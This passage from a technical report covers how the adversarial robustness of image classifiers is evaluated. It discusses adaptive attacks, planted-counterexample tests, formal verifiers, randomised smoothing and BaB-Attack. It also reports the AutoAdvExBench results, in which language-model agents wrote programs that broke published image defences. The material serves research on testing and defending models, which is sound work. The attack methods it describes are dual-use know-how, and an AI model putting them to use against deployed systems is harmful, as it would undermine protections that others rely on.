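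Combining this attack with an adapted version of APGD lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 10.9%. AutoAttack therefore broke about 27 of every 100 images, while the adaptive attacks broke about 78, which means AutoAttack missed roughly 65% of the images known to be vulnerable. About four in five of the images that survived AutoAttack were vulnerable to the adaptive attacks.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), who had co-developed the defence, reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that this produced changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and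 check them with a separate program, which is a simple safeguard because counterexamples are easy to verify. In a preliminary result, Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack within the budget is a model error. At a lecture, he showed the audience attacked pictures of a house, which the model called a road, and of the sea, which it called a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If people also see a road, it is hard to justify calling the image a counterexample. But two pictures and a restricted choice of labels can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found other successful changes that had no visible meaning.

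### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so most defences are never tested against a good one. AI agents could change that by writing the attacks themselves. AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model, given a defence's code and 1,000 images, can write a program that breaks the defence. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 that Google engineers rewrote as teaching exercises. An attack counts as a success if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original level.

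In early 2025, the best agent on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and found a useful gradient direction for 13. When a defence's gradients gave no useful direction for an attack, the agent never found the right fix. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that all the agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. These models are now well over a year old, and current agents would probably do much better.

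In the early tests, an agent's attack on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so developers could run an adaptive attack on every new defence before publishing it. A successful attack would be as conclusive as any other, provided the images stay within the perturbation budget, but a failed one would be hard to interpret without measuring how well the agent attacks that kind of defence.

### Planting counterexamples to test the attack

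According to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, AutoAttack has automatically checked since September 2021 for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, such as random defences. A warning is a good reason to test the defence another way, but the absence of a warning doesn't measure how much the attack missed.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test that plants a counterexample and measures whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the tester samples some points well inside the permitted region and at least one on its edge. The tester then replaces the network's last layer with a new one trained to separate the inner points from the edge points. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the modified network gives the original image one label and the edge points another.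 The edge points are within the budget, so a counterexample certainly exists. If perfect separation isn't possible, the tester skips that image. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything in it that masks gradients is still there.

The tester now runs the original attack on the modified network. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries, because passing the test is weak evidence that the attack works well if random guessing can pass it too.

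They applied this test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences that turned out to be flawed, and eleven of the evaluations failed. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found only 4% of the planted counterexamples. The code had left some of the network's normalisation layers in training mode, which changed the model during the attack. With this corrected and PGD run for 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found all the planted counterexamples and reduced robust accuracy to 1% or less. Another evaluation had ignored the defence's detector. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

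Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack was sound, but the developers had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so on misclassified images it sometimes corrected the error. The test can't detect this because the modified network labels every original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

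An attack can also fail the test even when it is good enough to break the defence. Four of the improved attacks failed it, including two components of AutoAttack. They greatly reduced the measured robustness but still missed planted counterexamples, which suggests that even stronger attacks were possible.

Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere passed this test on only 60% of images. Running the test before publication would have exposed the problem without a better attack. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. If an attack finds the planted counterexample on all of 100 images, its miss rate for planted counterexamples is below about 3% with 95% confidence. But natural counterexamples may be harder to find, because they depend on the original last layer and may occupy much smaller parts of the region.

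### What the canary audit measures

Jung and Szyller also plant something in their audit, but it is the mislabelled training images described earlier, which they call canaries. To choose them, they first train a reference network and use it to estimate how low each training image's margin could go within the budget:

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert_1 .$$

This would be the exact minimum if the margin changed linearly and pixel values had no limits. The images with the lowest *s* become the canaries, and each gets the label of the highest-scoring wrong class. After training a new network, Jung and Szyller use 20 steps of PGD to push each canary back to its true label.

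The figures reported earlier, 36.82% attack success on ordinary images and 91.10% recovery on canaries, come from standard (Madry) adversarial training with 500 canaries, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The network learned the false label for 337 of them, and the attack recovered 307 of those. The other 163 are excluded from the recovery rate because the attack had no learned false label to undo. Half the usual budget was enough to recover 61.13% of the learned canaries.

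The audit didn't use AutoAttack, and its high figure counts successful attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the miss rate of either AutoAttack or PGD. Nothing guarantees that a canary can be recovered within the budget, so the 30 that resisted may be robust or may have counterexamples that PGD missed. Zimmermann and colleagues' test can distinguish these cases because it is constructed so that a counterexample exists.

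What we can learn about ordinary images from the gap depends on how much of it comes from the false labels and how much from choosing images near the boundary. The audit's TRADES results help separate the two. With randomly chosen images and random wrong labels, recovery was 52.27%, compared with 38.78% attack success on ordinary images. With the audit's preferred canaries, the figures were 64.29% and 38.65%. About half the gap therefore remained when images were not selected for being near the boundary, though the random result is based on only 88 learned canaries.

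They also audited two certified defences, one based on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. Canaries had much smaller certified regions than ordinary images, and no attack recovered a canary inside its certified region.

### How far adaptive attacks can go

Zhang and colleagues describe evaluating a defence as applying known techniques until it breaks or the tester has nothing left to try. A break settles the question, because a better attack could only lower the robust accuracy. The version of Ensemble everything everywhere that they tested, for example, has a CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of at most about 11%. If the defence doesn't break, the tester has another failed search, whose miss rate is lower than AutoAttack's but usually unknown. Later work repeatedly found evaluations of DiffPure too weak, even though several of them were adaptive.

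The record of attacks on earlier defences helps in judging a new one. According to Zhang and colleagues, every empirical defence of this kind has eventually been broken except those based on adversarial training. That may overstate the failure rate, because researchers tend to attack defences they already suspect and seldom publish attacks that fail. Still, a new defence with a novel preprocessing step and 70% under AutoAttack deserves much less trust than an adversarially trained network with the same score, because people have been trying to break adversarially trained networks since 2018. The difference would narrow if an adaptive attack found nearly all the counterexamples planted in the new defence but failed to break the defence itself, though this wouldn't prove that any particular surviving image is robust.

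## What a verifier proves and what it costs

To prove that one image is robust, a verifier has to account for every image in the permitted region without trying them one at a time. It calculates with ranges of values instead of single values, which gives a lower bound on the margin across the whole region.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. The input *x* can be anything from −1 to 1. Each neuron applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The margin is

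$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Whatever *x* is, one ReLU outputs zero and the other outputs the size of *x*, so the margin is 1.5 − |*x*|. Its minimum is 0.5, at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, and the robustness claim is true. A verifier can't rely on this kind of shortcut, because real networks have hundreds or thousands of ReLUs spread over several layers. (A nearly identical toy network serves as the running example of Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2020) in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.)

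### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation passes the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The margin is lowest when both outputs are 1, which gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", although the network is robust.

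The bound is correct but loose. The two ReLUs can never both output 1, because the first does so only when *x* = 1 and the second only when *x* = −1. Interval bounds still allow for this impossible case because they treat the two neurons as independent. In a deep network the error builds up, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. However, the method is fast. According to Li and colleagues, a network with *l* layers of *w* neurons takes on the order of *lw*² operations to bound, the same order as running the network once.

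### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's input *z* is always positive or always negative in the region, its ReLU is simply a straight line. The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, whose input ranges from some *l* < 0 to some *u* > 0. For these, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with one straight line above it and one below:

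$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m(x) \;\ge\; 1.5 - \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{1-x}{2} = 0.5 .$$

The two occurrences of *x* cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. CROWN, the method behind many current verifiers, does this for whole networks. It works back from the margin to the input, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, whichever keeps the bound valid. The result is a linear function of the pixels that is never above the margin. Its minimum is easy to compute by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. With ten classes, the verifier compares the correct class with each of the nine others.

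Linear relaxation doesn't always succeed. Suppose that a network has two separate neurons that compute the same value, and its margin is 0.3 + ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*). The true margin is 0.3 everywhere. CROWN uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second, which gives

$$m(x) \;\ge\; 0.3 + \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} = -0.2 + \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x .$$

With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.7, no better than interval bounds. With α = ½, it is −0.2. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good slopes, but no slope gives a bound above −0.2 here, so the verifier still returns "unknown".

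### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. In the second network, if *x* is at least 0, both ReLUs equal *x* and cancel. If *x* is at most 0, both are zero. The linear bound is 0.3 in each case, and the two cases cover the whole region, so the claim holds. Splitting also makes the crude interval bound sufficient for the first network. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always zero, so the bound is 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half.

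Branch and bound repeats this as needed. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, the verifier keeps a list of unsolved cases, takes one, splits it and computes a lower bound on the margin in each part. A part with a positive bound is settled. The verifier also evaluates the margin at particular inputs and stops if one gives a negative margin, because that input is a counterexample. Unsettled parts go back on the list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. Modern implementations handle many cases at once on a graphics processor and include an attack. For example, the verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) works on up to 2,000 cases in parallel and repeatedly runs a 500-step gradient attack to look for counterexamples.

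A verifier can split either an input's range or a ReLU. Splitting input ranges works well when the network has few inputs. In an image with hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds, so verifiers usually split an unstable ReLU into an active case (*z* ≥ 0) and an inactive case (*z* ≤ 0). This makes the method complete, because once every unstable ReLU has been split, the network is linear within each case and the verifier can compute the minimum exactly.

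Which ReLU the verifier splits strongly affects how many cases remain. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of candidate splits before committing to one, and solves up to 57% more problems within the time limit. Reusing finished work also helps. If the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them active. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) adds this constraint to all the other cases.

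### The mixed-integer formulation

The same problem can go to a general-purpose optimisation program. For each unstable neuron with input *z* and output *y*, we add a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le u\,\delta,\qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

The constraints force *y* to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal *z* when δ = 1. Everything else in the network is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers. The solver minimises the margin subject to these constraints.

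The first toy network has two switches and therefore four settings. When only the first neuron is active, *x* is at least 0 and the lowest margin is 0.5. The lowest margin is also 0.5 when only the second is active. When both are active or both are inactive, *x* must be 0 and the margin is 1.5. The exact minimum over all four settings is 0.5.

If we let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Liao and colleagues give a short proof that this permits exactly the triangle bounded below by the ReLU's two lines, 0 and *z*, and above by the upper line given earlier. Linear relaxation is therefore the mixed-integer program without the whole-number requirement, and each ReLU split in branch and bound restores that requirement for one neuron.

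### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the instance, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one such problem would give one for all of them.

One of the proof's two parts shows that the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021) do this in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The guess leaves only a linear program, so a correct guess leads quickly to a counterexample.

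The other part shows that the problem is at least as hard as the rest, by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Each variable becomes one input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For images, this is the region around a mid-grey picture with ε = 0.5. The clause above becomes the term ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 0 for every other combination of true and false. Each variable also adds a term such as *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1), which is zero if *a* is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The margin is the sum of all these terms, so it is never negative, and it is zero only at an input that represents true and false values satisfying every clause. Since a margin of zero counts as a failure, a counterexample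 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast and complete could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

This also helps explain why proving robustness is harder than refuting it. A counterexample is a short proof that a robustness claim is false. If every true robustness claim had a similarly short proof, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Approximate verification is also hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can always certify even a fixed fraction of the largest budget for which an image is robust.

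A verifier's running time depends largely on how many cases it has to check. With *k* unstable ReLUs, Liu and colleagues give the worst case as 2ᵏ. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ cases, yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of them. A single bound often settles a huge number of cases at once, so the verifier never checks most of them individually. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and how close a network comes to it depends largely on how many ReLUs the verifier has to split before its bounds become positive.

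Extra time helps little if the verifier has to split many ReLUs. The number of cases it can process grows in proportion to the time, while the number it needs to process doubles with each additional ReLU it has to split. Running for 2,000 seconds instead of 10 allows 200 times as many cases, enough for fewer than eight more splits along every branch. On the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs described earlier, Liao and colleagues found that the extra time raised the share of images that α,β-CROWN proved robust only from 33% to 40%.

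### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make verification much easier by training the network for it. Ordinary training computes the loss from the network's scores on each image, while certified training computes it from bounds on those scores over the whole region. With interval bounds, for example, the program computes the loss from the lowest score the bounds allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class. Training then adjusts the weights so that the correct class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest score on as many images as possible.

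If training halves the weight on each ReLU in the first toy network, the margin becomes 1.5 − ½ReLU(*x*) − ½ReLU(−*x*). The interval bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so even the crudest method proves the claim without any splits. But the margin also becomes half as sensitive to *x*. A classifier needs some sensitivity to its input to tell similar classes apart, so the constraints that keep the bounds tight tend to reduce accuracy.

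Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods still rely on interval bounds, but developers can adjust how strongly these bounds influence the training. They object that most papers tune a method to one balance between accuracy and robustness, chosen to beat earlier results, when a fair comparison would cover the whole range of balances. This matters when neither method is better on both measures, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), where the new method, AD-CERT, generally has higher certified accuracy, while a rival called CC-DIST generally classifies more unmodified images correctly.

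Networks trained this way lose a lot of accuracy at the usual budgets. Ladner and colleagues include results for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, it classifies 83.54% of unmodified images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. At ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. The top network on RobustBench, also built for ε = 8/255, classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly, but it is far larger, so certified training doesn't account for the whole difference.

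Even these networks take a lot of computing time to verify. The same results cover six networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, which used about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Time-outs can also make it impossible to rank networks by robustness. At ε = 2/255, a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but it timed out on 14.33% of images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. If all the images that timed out were robust, the wider network would have the higher accuracy, 74.61% against 72.62%.

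### What complete verifiers can handle

Complete verifiers can now settle problems that they could not settle in 2017. The original checks on the aircraft networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a single graphics processor for this and other sets of problems in Ladner and colleagues' report. "Settled" includes proofs and counterexamples.

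| Problems | Network size | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Certified-training networks | seven layers | 6 min on average | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
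| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

Each set's organisers chose which problems to include, so these shares are not certified accuracies. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, they left out images that plain CROWN could verify. For the certified-training networks, 36 of the 60 problems come from images that took more than 100 seconds or timed out in the earlier run.

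The last row looks like a breakthrough in scale, but some of those 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. With one free pixel, most neurons barely move and very few ReLUs are unstable. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller and much harder. Besides ReLUs, transformers contain operations that are difficult to enclose between straight lines, and the designers had already cut these networks to two or three layers and set ε to only 1/255. (Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" on all 200 transformer problems. This set of problems is a weak check on that result, because its designers had removed the images on which they found counterexamples.)

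How a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. In tests by Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took two seconds per image on a network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify, but an average of 1,026 seconds on the ordinary MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. Other exact methods did little better with 10,000 seconds per image. A full mixed-integer program proved 40% of the images robust, Marabou proved 28%, and nnenum proved 49%.

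Combining methods helps more than running one for longer. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN briefly to decide the easy images. For the rest, they solve many small mixed-integer programs, each treating only the most important ReLUs exactly and relaxing the others. This reduced the undecided images on the MNIST network from 50 to 13. Tighter bounds can also replace some of the splitting. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) improves the relaxation used in SDP-CROWN. On its test networks, the improved bound did better without any splits than branch-and-bound verifiers did with 150 seconds per problem.

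One sound verifier's proof is enough to certify an image, so a user can run a fast verifier first and a slower one only on the images the first couldn't certify. On one MNIST network, Maleki and colleagues used this approach to raise certified accuracy from 22%, with the slower verifier alone, to 36%, and to cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. Certified accuracy rose because the slower verifier had failed to finish on some images that the fast one could certify.

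### Randomised smoothing

For larger models, researchers often accept a guarantee that holds with high probability. Randomised smoothing provides one by replacing the original network (the base network) with a smoothed model, which runs the base network on many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common label. The smoothed model's answer changes only gradually as the image changes, regardless of the base network's internal structure.

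Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the base network labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "cat". If an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by *r* as well. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to this movement separates the "cat" inputs from the rest, because no other arrangement with the same *p* loses as large a share of the cloud. The share of "cat" then falls to

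$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as *r* is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, then *R* = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No change with a Euclidean length below 0.32 can alter the smoothed model's label.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the tester estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies get that label, the radius rises only to 0.95. At this confidence level, a tester who certifies 10,000 images should expect at most ten false certificates. The method is therefore not strictly sound as this report uses the term, but the tester can limit how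 often it errs by choosing the confidence level.

Because smoothing only needs to run the base network, it works on very large models. In the survey by Li and colleagues, methods of this kind are the only ones that scale to ImageNet. But the radius limits the Euclidean length of the change, which guarantees little per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by ε produces a change of length ε × √3,072, or about 55ε. A radius of 0.32 therefore covers only about 1.5/255 per pixel, much less than the usual 8/255. Adding more noise increases the radius through σ, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers *p*.

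The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, and the base network may have counterexamples very close to the same image. Smoothing can even favour a base network whose nearest counterexample is closer. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, one classifier has no counterexamples near the image but gets most of the surrounding region wrong, while another has a counterexample nearby but gets most of the region right. After smoothing, only the second classifies the image correctly. Deploying the base network alone to save computing time loses the guarantee, which requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction.

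### Bounding the share of violations

Sampling can also support a weaker claim about the original network. Suppose we draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and the network classifies all of them correctly. If counterexamples made up a share *p* of the region, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, so we can say with 95% confidence that counterexamples make up at most about 0.03% of the region.

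The network may still have a counterexample that is easy to find. Suppose it misclassifies the MNIST 7 only when 20 particular pixels are all in the top quarter of their permitted ranges. Only about one in a trillion permitted images (0.25²⁰) meet this condition, so 10,000 random samples will almost certainly miss them. But if the margin falls steadily as these pixels brighten, a gradient attack would probably find a counterexample within a few steps. Using random sampling to establish a bound as low as one in a trillion would take about three trillion samples without a failure, or nearly ten years at 10,000 images a second.

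The number of samples needed also depends on the question. Baluta and colleagues calculate that a simple estimate of whether the share of counterexamples is above or below 10%, to within 0.1 percentage points and with 99% confidence, needs over 55 million samples. On a large image network, that would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Their tool, PROVERO, uses a series of statistical tests that need less computation and finishes within an hour. They also use it to find the largest ε at which the share of counterexamples stays below a small threshold. This value correlates strongly with the size of the changes that gradient attacks need. It can therefore help compare two networks, but it doesn't give the distance to the nearest counterexample for either.

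Some tools called verifiers give only statistical answers. Ladner and colleagues list NNV, which switches to a sampling-based method for larger networks, and SobolBox, whose developer describes its "proved" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Users should check which kind of guarantee "proved" refers to.

| Result | Model it covers | What it rules out | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from a sound verifier | The original network | Every counterexample in the region | None from sampling |
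| Smoothing certificate | The smoothed model | Every counterexample within the radius *R* | Set by the tester, such as 0.1% |
| No violation in 10,000 random samples | The original network | A share of counterexamples above about 0.03% | 5% |

The right guarantee depends on where the input changes come from. For random sensor noise, a bound on the share of violations may be enough, provided the test samples follow the same distribution as the noise. An adversary doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low share offers little protection. An operator who expects attacks needs one of the other two guarantees, and for a large model that usually means deploying a smoothed version of it.

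## Inputs that neither attacks nor verifiers settle

The share of test inputs that remain undecided is the gap between the two bounds on true robust accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \text{robust accuracy under attack} - \text{certified accuracy}.$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 test inputs, the bounds of 60% and 45% leave 150 inputs undecided. If the true robust accuracy is 58%, then 20 of these have counterexamples that the attack missed. The other 130 are robust, but the verifier failed to prove it because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time.

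The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from loose proofs and how much from attacks that missed adversarial examples, but a better tool can. In the comparison by Chiu and colleagues, one verifier's certified accuracy was 61 points higher than another's on the same network, so at least 61 points of the weaker verifier's 70-point gap came from loose proofs. The other nine points could have either cause.

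### Exact answers on small networks

Researchers can measure how much an attack misses by running a complete verifier on the same inputs until it finishes. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) did this with Reluplex, one image at a time. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the tester searches for a counterexample within some distance of the image, and each time one is found, repeats the search with a smaller distance. When the verifier proves that none exists within the smaller distance, the last counterexample is the closest one, up to the size of the final reduction. The tester can then measure how much further away an ordinary attack's best result is. Reluplex was too slow to do this for large networks.

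*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended exact comparison to whole test sets. Its verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex and settled every test image on several MNIST networks. For two of these networks, at a budget of 0.1, verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The table compares the exact results with PGD. The four convolutional networks have the same architecture but different weights. The last column is the miss rate, the share of vulnerable images on which PGD failed.

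| MNIST network | ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | PGD's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

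In the first row, PGD missed one vulnerable image in nine but overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.27 points, because few images were vulnerable. In the last row, more images were vulnerable and PGD missed a larger share of them, so it overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten points.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss counterexamples for images where the smallest change that fools the network was close to ε. That makes sense, because these images have counterexamples only near the edge of the permitted region.

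Only one attack was shown to miss these, and AutoAttack is stronger. Other attacks of the time could also be improved. On ReLU networks, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, tested an attack that doesn't use gradient descent or need a step size. It gave robust accuracies similar to or significantly lower than those from PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

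In the exact tests, the gap also depended heavily on training. Tjeng and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The verifier settled every image for the network with certified training, taking 3.5 seconds on average. For the adversarially trained network, it averaged 136 seconds and left 3% of images undecided after 20 minutes each. The adversarially trained network had about 546 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with 121 for the other.

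### BaB-Attack

When both strong attacks and a verifier have failed on an input, a search of a different kind may still find a counterexample. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, built such a search, BaB-Attack, from the branch-and-bound methods that verifiers use. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked Ensemble everything everywhere.)

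BaB-Attack searches over activation patterns. For a given image, each ReLU is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the image's pattern is the list of these states. In the first toy network of the previous section, *x* = 0.7 has the pattern (1, 0) and *x* = −0.7 has (0, 1). The network is linear across images with the same pattern, so a linear program can find the lowest margin among them exactly. A gradient attack moves the image in small steps and can get stuck where every small step raises the margin. A search over patterns can jump to a distant group of images without passing through those in between.

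There are far too many patterns to check them all, so BaB-Attack runs two selective searches at once:

- The top-down search starts with no ReLU fixed and fixes eight more in each round, which splits every case into 256. α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin in each case, and the search discards the cases with positive bounds. It keeps a random selection of the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and passes the most promising to a mixed-integer solver.
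- The bottom-up search starts from near misses, which are images with a small positive margin that PGD or an earlier step has found. It keeps the ReLU states that the near misses have in common, frees the states on which they differ, and asks the solver for the lowest margin. The result joins the pool of near misses for the next round.

A verifier usually works on the case with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow search tree. This suits a proof, which has to cover every case. An attack needs only one counterexample, so BaB-Attack searches a few cases in depth.

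Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks, using all 10,000 test inputs for each. They first ran two kinds of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and then AutoAttack. When all three attacks failed on an input, they used α,β-CROWN to try to prove it robust. They then ran BaB-Attack for up to an hour on each input that remained undecided. The last two columns of the table are percentages of the inputs on which the first three attacks failed.

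| Network | ε | Survived attacks | Undecided | Broken by BaB-Attack | Known to be vulnerable | Possibly vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,218 | 47 | 20 | 0.24% | 0.57% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 7,362 | 616 | 32 | 0.43% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,899 | 151 | 3 | 0.06% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 5,230 | 265 | 1 | 0.02% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 5,349 | 914 | 6 | 0.11% | 17% |
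| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 2,107 | 1,207 | 26 | 1.2% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 5,015 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 2,244 | 1 | not tested | 0% | 0.04% |

On network A, robust accuracy under attack was 82.18%. Counting BaB-Attack's successes as well, true robust accuracy is between 81.71% and 81.98%, so the attacks overestimated it by less than half a point. On B, the attacks gave 73.62%, and the true value is between 67.46% and 73.30%. On F, they gave 21.07%, and the true value is between 9.00% and 20.81%.

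G and H had certified training, which explains why almost none of their inputs were left undecided. Most of the others had adversarial training. The main text describes F as adversarially trained, but the appendix lists its training as ordinary, which would fit its low scores.

The percentages in the table show how far to trust a survivor. They aren't miss rates, which are the share of all vulnerable inputs that the attacks missed. On F, the attacks broke 4,207 inputs, so even if all 1,207 undecided inputs were vulnerable, the miss rate would be only 22%. The figure of 57% is much higher because few inputs survived. By the same calculation, the highest possible miss rate on any of the eight networks is 31%, on E.

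Running the usual attacks for longer found few counterexamples. On B's 616 undecided inputs, FAB with extra restarts and a more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack found none, and Square Attack with more queries found three. A mixed-integer solver alone found counterexamples for 20 inputs, averaging 37 minutes per success, while BaB-Attack found them for 32 inputs in under three minutes each.

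Most of BaB-Attack's successes on B depended on the bottom-up search. Without it, BaB-Attack broke only 10 inputs. The counterexamples it found may therefore mostly have activation patterns similar to those of images that PGD had already reached. BaB-Attack would be less likely to find any counterexamples with very different patterns.

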